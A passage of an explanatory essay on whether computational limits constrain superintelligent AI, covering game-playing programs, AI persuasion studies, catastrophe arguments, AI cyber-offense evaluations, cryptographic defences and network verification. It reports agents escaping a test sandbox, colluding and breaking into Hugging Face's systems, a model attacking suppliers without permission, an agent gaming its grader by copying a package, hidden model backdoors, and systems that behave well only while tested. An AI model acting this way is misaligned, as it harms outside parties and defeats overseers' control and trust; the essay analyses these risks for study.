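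Poker programs have used both approaches. In 2017 Libratus, written by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Two-player poker is zero-sum, and Libratus mostly aimed for an approximate equilibrium. It could win this way because, unlike in rock-paper-scissors, many bad choices in poker lose money even against an opponent who doesn't try to exploit them.

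With more than two players, playing an equilibrium no longer guarantees protection, because the other players may be following different equilibria. The same problem can arise when two people meet in a corridor. Both stepping to their left is one equilibrium and both stepping to their right is another, but they collide if each follows a different one. Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, therefore lacked this guarantee in six-player poker, but in 2019 it still beat elite professionals over 10,000 hands.

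Meta's Cicero played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate alliances and often betray them. In 40 online games in 2022, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top tenth of players with more than one game. It had no equilibrium guarantee either. Most of its opponents were not experts, so this result was weaker than those in poker.

### Persuading people

An agent may be able to change somebody's mind without being able to predict exactly what they will do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (June 2026). Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The researchers compared each change in rating with the change among people who had chatted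 about something non-political.

Ordinary people recruited online moved opinion by 4.7 points on average, compared with 7.2 for winners of an earlier persuasion tournament and 8.3 for 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them then practised against the AI and studied what it would have written in their place. They improved to 9.7 points, an increase small enough to be due to chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

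The AI's lead came from speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Speed is a constant-factor advantage, and it would probably be smaller in a spoken conversation. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, but people speak at around 150 and can't listen much faster than that.

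In the last experiment, the AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children. One persuader therefore did much better than another, even though Wojtowicz proved that persuasion is NP-complete. But moving someone 13 points on a policy question is far from being able to talk anyone into anything, and the participants had little to lose by changing their minds.

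### What perfect play can't do

Even a perfect player can't average more than the value of a zero-sum game against an opponent who plays it correctly. However intelligent Alice is, she will lose 12.5 cents a round on average if Bob shows heads 3/8 of the time, and he needs only an eight-sided die to do that. Her best option is to stop playing. In a fair game the value is zero, so perfect play guarantees only that she breaks even on average.

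Even perfect play can't win some positions, or even draw them. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that draughts on the standard 8 × 8 board is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. In chess, a king and rook can force checkmate against a lone king within 16 moves. Beginners learn the method, and a perfect program with the lone king will normally lose to anyone who knows it.

An opponent who randomises correctly can't be exploited. This defence is easy in simple games but much harder in complicated ones. No-limit hold'em has around 10¹⁶¹ situations, and a player needs suitable probabilities for each. The professionals who lost to Libratus could in principle have broken even, but they had no way to work out how.

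People could also use a similar machine. Two equally good poker programs break even against each other in the long run, so a superintelligence would gain little from its skill at any game that its rivals' machines play equally well. This protection weakens as the rivals fall further behind. Ord warns that recursive self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading AI system and one a few months behind. A rival three months behind has 84 per cent of the leader's capability if capability doubles every year, but 12.5 per cent if it doubles every month.

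### Strategy over years

In the 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that superior intelligence would help much less with long-term strategy than with short-term tasks. They accept that AI will surpass people in many fields and that someone may build an AI with long-term goals. But such an AI would compete against people who use their own AI systems for short-term work. They call a task short-term if its result, such as a program, a bridge design or a game of chess, can be judged on its own merits. It may take years to tell whether a strategy for a company or a country works.

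Barak and Edelman expect greater intelligence to help less as the time horizon grows, because the world is too chaotic to predict far ahead. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, a forecaster whose measurements are a thousand times more precise can look only about 20 days further ahead. Beyond some horizon, a sophisticated model does no better than a simple rule of thumb. They conclude that an AI engineer would be far more valuable than an AI chief executive.

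They support this with Swedish army test scores. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average man, while doctors scored about 1.2 above and earned a third as much. They argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, large companies would be run by people with scores in the top 0.1 per cent.

Commenters on the essay's LessWrong version pointed out that the scores are weak evidence, because companies also choose leaders for other qualities. Suppose firms picked the top 0.1 per cent of people on the sum of sixteen independent and equally important traits. Those people would average only about 0.84 standard deviations above the mean on each trait, even though every trait counted in their selection. The data also cover only human levels of ability, and a machine might be far outside that range.

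Another commenter restated the claim as "Humans are close to literal optimal performance on long term strategic tasks", which is much harder to believe than the claim that the future is unpredictable. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, objected to the argument from chaos. A chaotic system that stays within fixed bounds eventually loses all trace of its starting point, but wealth and technology have kept growing for centuries, so early advantages could last. Barak replied that a simple rule can capture such a steady trend and that the rest is noise, which complex strategies handle worse than simple ones.

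Barak is probably right that nobody benefits from a ten-year plan with a thousand branches. But an agent that can correct its course doesn't need a long forecast, just as someone balancing a broomstick doesn't need to know where it will lean in ten seconds. It can gather money and allies, which are useful in most futures, and respond to events faster than its rivals. Each response is a short-term task, and Barak and Edelman agree that AI will be strong at those. One commenter similarly argued that an AI with no long-term advantage could choose short plans that suit its strengths, such as breaking into computer networks. People with comparable AI systems could respond just as quickly, so the outcome would again depend on how large the gap was.

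Later evidence has weakened some of the essay's supporting claims. Barak and Edelman doubted that intelligence helps much with social manipulation, since clever people still struggle to get a toy away from a child. The persuasion experiments count against that, at least for adults in text conversations. Barak and Edelman also wrote that reinforcement learning had had very limited success outside games and similar settings, partly because rewards become rare in long tasks, since any step may lead to a dead end. AI companies have since used it widely to train models in mathematics and programming, though in these fields a computer can quickly check the result.

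The main claim is harder to test. The time horizons that METR measures have grown from minutes to many hours since the essay appeared, so AI now does well on a much wider range of tasks. But these are mostly software tasks with checkable results, which Barak and Edelman would call short-term regardless of how long they took. Andon Labs ran a closer test in early 2025, when it had language models manage a simulated vending-machine business over months of simulated time. The best model made more money on average than the one person who tried it, but every model had runs that went badly wrong, for instance because it misread a delivery schedule and never recovered. Those models are now far out of date, and they failed by losing track of simple facts, which has little to do with chaos. A proper test would compare companies run by AI with companies run by people who have AI advisers over several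 years, but AI agents capable of running a company have not existed for long enough.

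## Which conclusions about AI risk survive strong limits

Some conclusions about AI risk don't depend on how far machines could surpass people, which nobody knows. To identify them, suppose the critics are right on every point: better hardware and cleverer methods help only slightly with hard problems, each advance in AI takes far more research than the last, and no mind can reliably outplay a competent opponent. Suppose also that AI systems reach the level of human experts, which Naam and Walsh both thought possible, but never get far beyond it.

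### Claims that need exceptional intelligence

A very fast intelligence explosion requires AI research to stay easy enough for each generation to improve the next quickly. The limits rule this out, and with it goes part of a well-known argument for AI catastrophe. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, attributes the argument to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky and identifies three premises:

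1. Self-improving AI will quickly become so much more intelligent than people that they can't resist it.
2. A system of any intelligence could have almost any goal.
3. Almost any goal gives a system a reason to gather power and resources. A system that wants to prove theorems and one that wants to make paperclips could both use more computers.

Thorstad, a philosopher, rejects the first premise, partly because good ideas get harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty new medicines in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. He concludes that estimates such as Ord's 10 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 lack a firm scientific basis, at least if they rest on arguments of this kind. But there are other arguments, and the second and third premises also apply to a system no cleverer than a person.

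The next claim is that one system could gain decisive power by thought alone, perhaps by inventing a weapon that nobody can counter. This requires a huge lead over everyone else, which the limits don't allow. It also requires thinking to replace most experiments. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models an agent that tests hypotheses one at a time. With probability β, the agent deliberately picks a useful hypothesis. Otherwise it picks at random, and a random pick is useful with probability r, so a test succeeds with probability β + (1 − β)r.

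If half of all hypotheses are useful, a clever agent with β = 0.9 finds useful ones 1.7 times as fast as an ordinary agent with β = 0.1. If only 1 per cent are useful, it is about 8 times as fast, and its advantage can never exceed a factor of 9. In Luuk's simulations, even an agent that always chose the best hypothesis needed about 95 times as long when each test took 100 times as long.

The maximum of 9 comes from the choice of β. If the ordinary agent had β = 0.001, the clever one could be up to 900 times as fast, and nobody knows the right value for people looking for a major invention. The clever agent in the model also can't design a quicker test. But Luuk's point about waiting for physical experiments is sound, and he makes an exception for purely digital work, where a test may take a fraction of a second.

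The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, arguing that power, meaning the ability to change the world, matters more for risk than intelligence does. A brilliant system that can only answer questions may be less dangerous than a mediocre one that runs a power grid. They would therefore limit what AI systems can do. Luuk agrees, and Benthall similarly wanted people to worry less about superintelligence and more about who can collect and store data.

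If an AI system is dangerous because of what it controls, a limit on its intelligence doesn't make it safe. Encouragingly, people can restrict a system's access without knowing how to limit its intelligence. But companies have a strong reason to expand that access, since an assistant that can send emails and run programs is more useful than one that can't.

### Claims that need only competence

Many AI systems might gain power together even if none is cleverer than a human expert. Holden Karnofsky argued in 2022 that whoever trains the first human-level system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for a year. *Complexity no Bar to AI* similarly argues that software copies of human brains would be no better than people at NP-hard problems but could still transform society through their numbers. If they could divide the work perfectly, a million copies working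 at human speed would do as much in a day as one expert would in 2,700 years.

The copies would need computers, which the owners could switch off. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* describes tests of the skills a system would need to spread itself across the internet. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models' success rates rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years. In December 2025 it still thought models were unlikely to succeed outside the laboratory, and it had no evidence that any had tried to spread without being told to.

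People could also lose control gradually, without any system seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation. If AI does the work more cheaply, that dependence shrinks. AI only has to be good enough and cheap enough for this to happen. The limits might slow the process and give people more time to respond, but they don't prevent it.

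Deliberate misuse requires AI to give people skills that some experts already have. Complexity doesn't put those skills out of reach, because people have already learned them. Transformer reports that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable protocol for one dangerous laboratory task as those with only the internet. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so its developers can't control who uses it. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that these models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber skills, and that users can easily bypass their safeguards. Complexity limits do make it less likely that someone could use AI to invent an entirely new kind of weapon.

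The last claim is that AI systems may have misaligned goals, which are goals their developers didn't intend. A system's goals depend on how developers train it, and even a system of modest intelligence can have misaligned ones. AISI found in September 2026 that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The limits reduce the damage that one such system could do, but they don't improve its goals.

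| Claim | What it requires of AI | Effect of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| A very fast intelligence explosion | Research that stays easy as AI improves | Removed |
| One system gains decisive power by thought alone | A huge lead, and thinking that replaces experiments | Greatly weakened |
| Many copies gain power together | Expert-level skill and cheap copies | Untouched |
| People gradually lose control | Work that is good enough and cheaper than people's | Untouched, though it may happen more slowly |
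| Deliberate misuse | Skills that some experts already have | Untouched for known kinds of harm |
| Misaligned goals | No particular level of intelligence | Untouched, though one system could do less damage |

The optimists would gain a lot if the first two claims were false, because developers would be more likely to get a second chance after a mistake and governments would have less reason to take emergency measures. Adams opposes nationalising the AI industry or banning whole areas of research, and says that anyone who wants such measures should offer a theory as rigorous as complexity theory. Proof of the strong limits would refute a case for these measures that rests only on a sudden intelligence explosion, but not a case for tighter security based on what AI systems have already done.

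### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 difficult computer-security tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that these included 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Stuck agents escaped their isolated test environment and searched for answers elsewhere. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained some private data and passwords.

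In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) reports that she and other outside investigators found that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating, and 700 of them worked together on the attack. According to OpenAI, 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board came from the 198 unsolved ones.

Adams expects hard problems to limit AI systems as they limit people. These agents faced problems that were too hard for them, some of which may have had no solution. Instead of giving up, they looked for workarounds, and these involved other people's computers.

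The agents didn't need to be brilliant strategists to do this. They were dangerous because they were persistent, there were many of them, and they had access to a shared system. Most already had the answer they were looking for, but wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found it. Their attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores. They sometimes got in each other's way, and a few refused to take part.

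Ordinary precautions might have prevented the attack, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view. OpenAI, which called the incident a "warning shot", had not applied its usual safeguards to the test. It later found that its normal ChatGPT setup could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym tests. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. These are the company's own estimates, made after it knew what to look for.

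### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI builds simulated company networks to test whether AI systems can break into them. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. If every step is equally likely to succeed and one failure ends the attempt, those rates correspond to about 98.4 and 96.3 per cent per step. On that assumption, a difference of about two percentage points per step doubles the completion rate, so AI systems that are only slightly better than their rivals could still get very different results.

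That network was small and had weak defences. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder network with stronger security and no deliberate way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the model's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

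Even with twelve successes out of twelve, the true success rate could still be as low as 78 per cent, and the result applies only to this network. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), who warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on real software and hardware, the model solved 39 per cent of the "Hard" challenges but none of the "Elite" ones.

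These models clearly still can't break into some systems. But an attacker needs only one flaw in one network, not a method that works on every possible network, and many organisations have flaws that people have known about for years. NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations open to AI that finds and exploits such weaknesses. In December, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department.

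### Building defences on hard problems

Adams suggests protecting people by surrounding AI systems with computationally hard problems, much as cryptographers force an attacker to solve one, but he doesn't give a design.

Computational limits protect secrets extremely well. Trying every 128-bit key at a billion billion keys a second would take about ten trillion years. A superintelligence without the key would need to find a flaw in the cipher or in the way people use it. If the cipher is sound, Adams is right that intelligence makes no difference.

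The same mathematics can protect machinery. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute but anyone can check. If a power station obeys only signed commands, an AI system without the key can't forge one. The operators can split the key among five people so that any three can use it but any two together learn nothing about it. Luuk recommends similar arrangements, in which several people or a separate physical device must approve important actions.

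But basing a cipher on an NP-hard problem doesn't guarantee that it's secure, because the problem's typical instances may be easy. One of Adams's examples of a hard problem is choosing the most valuable items that fit in a bag. This is a version of the knapsack problem, the basis for the cipher that Shamir broke.

Even sound encryption protects information only while it stays encrypted. People have to decrypt a file to read it, and they have to keep the key somewhere. An attacker can steal the key, exploit a mistake in the software or persuade somebody to help, all of which are usually easier than breaking the cipher. Heartbleed, a bug researchers found in widely used encryption software in 2014, could reveal a server's secret keys although the ciphers were sound. Branwen concludes that the exact difficulty of factoring is often one of the least important influences on a system's security.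 OpenAI doesn't mention a broken cipher in its account of the Hugging Face intrusion.

In 2010 Paul Christiano suggested running a potentially dangerous AI under homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data without decrypting it. The AI couldn't read or alter anything outside its own computation, and only the key holder could read its answer. This would be very slow with known methods. The encryption also offers no protection once the key holder decrypts the answer and acts on it, since the answer might be bad advice or a program with a hidden flaw.

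### Hard problems for the defenders

People who want to show that an AI system is safe face hard problems too. They may want to prove, for example, that no input can make a neural network give a certain dangerous output. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that such questions are NP-complete for a common kind of network, whose units replace negative numbers with zero.

The proof turns a satisfiability formula into a network. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The condition "*a*, or *b*, or not *c*" becomes

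1 − max(0, 1 − *a* − *b* − (1 − *c*)),

which equals 1 if at least one part of the condition is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up the results for all the conditions. With m conditions, its output reaches m only if some choice of inputs makes every condition true at once. (Inputs between 0 and 1 could spoil this, but extra units can detect them, because the distance between x and ½ equals ½ only when x is 0 or 1.) A fast method for proving that a network's output never reaches a given value would therefore solve satisfiability.

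This is a worst-case result, like those the critics use, and it doesn't show that the networks people train are hard to verify. Katz and colleagues used a program to prove several properties of networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. Each network had 300 units, and each unit's output could be either zero or not zero, which allows about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. The program avoided checking most of them. But today's language models are far larger than these networks.

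Someone may also deliberately make a network hard to check. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed how a dishonest developer could use digital signatures to hide a backdoor in a model. The model behaves normally unless its input carries a valid signature. An inspector who can only try inputs and look at the outputs would have to forge a signature to find one that triggers the backdoor. The difficulty of forging signatures, which keeps an AI system out of the power station, would also protect the backdoor from the inspector.

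Defenders have a great advantage because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. If a computer has checked every line of an AI system's proof in Lean, a mathematician can accept the proof without trusting the system. People could safely use far more intelligent systems for this kind of work.

This advantage depends on specifying exactly what counts as a correct answer. There is no formula for a wise foreign policy, or for a computer program that does what its users want and nothing harmful. Even when a check exists, a system may pass it in the wrong way. OpenAI found that an agent that was supposed to recreate a software package had instead obtained the original, submitted a copy and received a high reward. The grader had checked the result but not how the agent produced it.

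### If the limits are weaker

Without the strong limits, an intelligence explosion becomes possible again, though someone would still have to show that the returns to AI research are high enough. One system could also more plausibly gain decisive power, because a large lead might let it find weaknesses and inventions that everyone else had missed. The system would still need access to the outside world and, for many inventions, time for experiments.

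The other claims become stronger too. A million copies of a superhuman researcher could do things that a million ordinary experts could not. People might hand over decisions sooner and understand them less well. Criminals could get help with kinds of harm that no expert knows how to cause today. Misaligned goals would be much more dangerous, because a system cleverer than its overseers might recognise their tests and behave well until it had enough power to pursue those goals openly.

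Defenders would also have better tools. A software company could use its best model to find and repair flaws before releasing a program. Open-weight models take four to seven months to catch up with the best closed models, which gives defenders some time if they can get the closed models first and make repairs quickly enough.

The limits could also fail separately. AI research might be much easier than the critics expect while cryptography remains secure, and then a superintelligence without the key still couldn't forge a signed command. A practical fast algorithm for NP-complete problems would break most of the encryption in use today, but it would also let defenders quickly check a neural network for any dangerous output they could define precisely.
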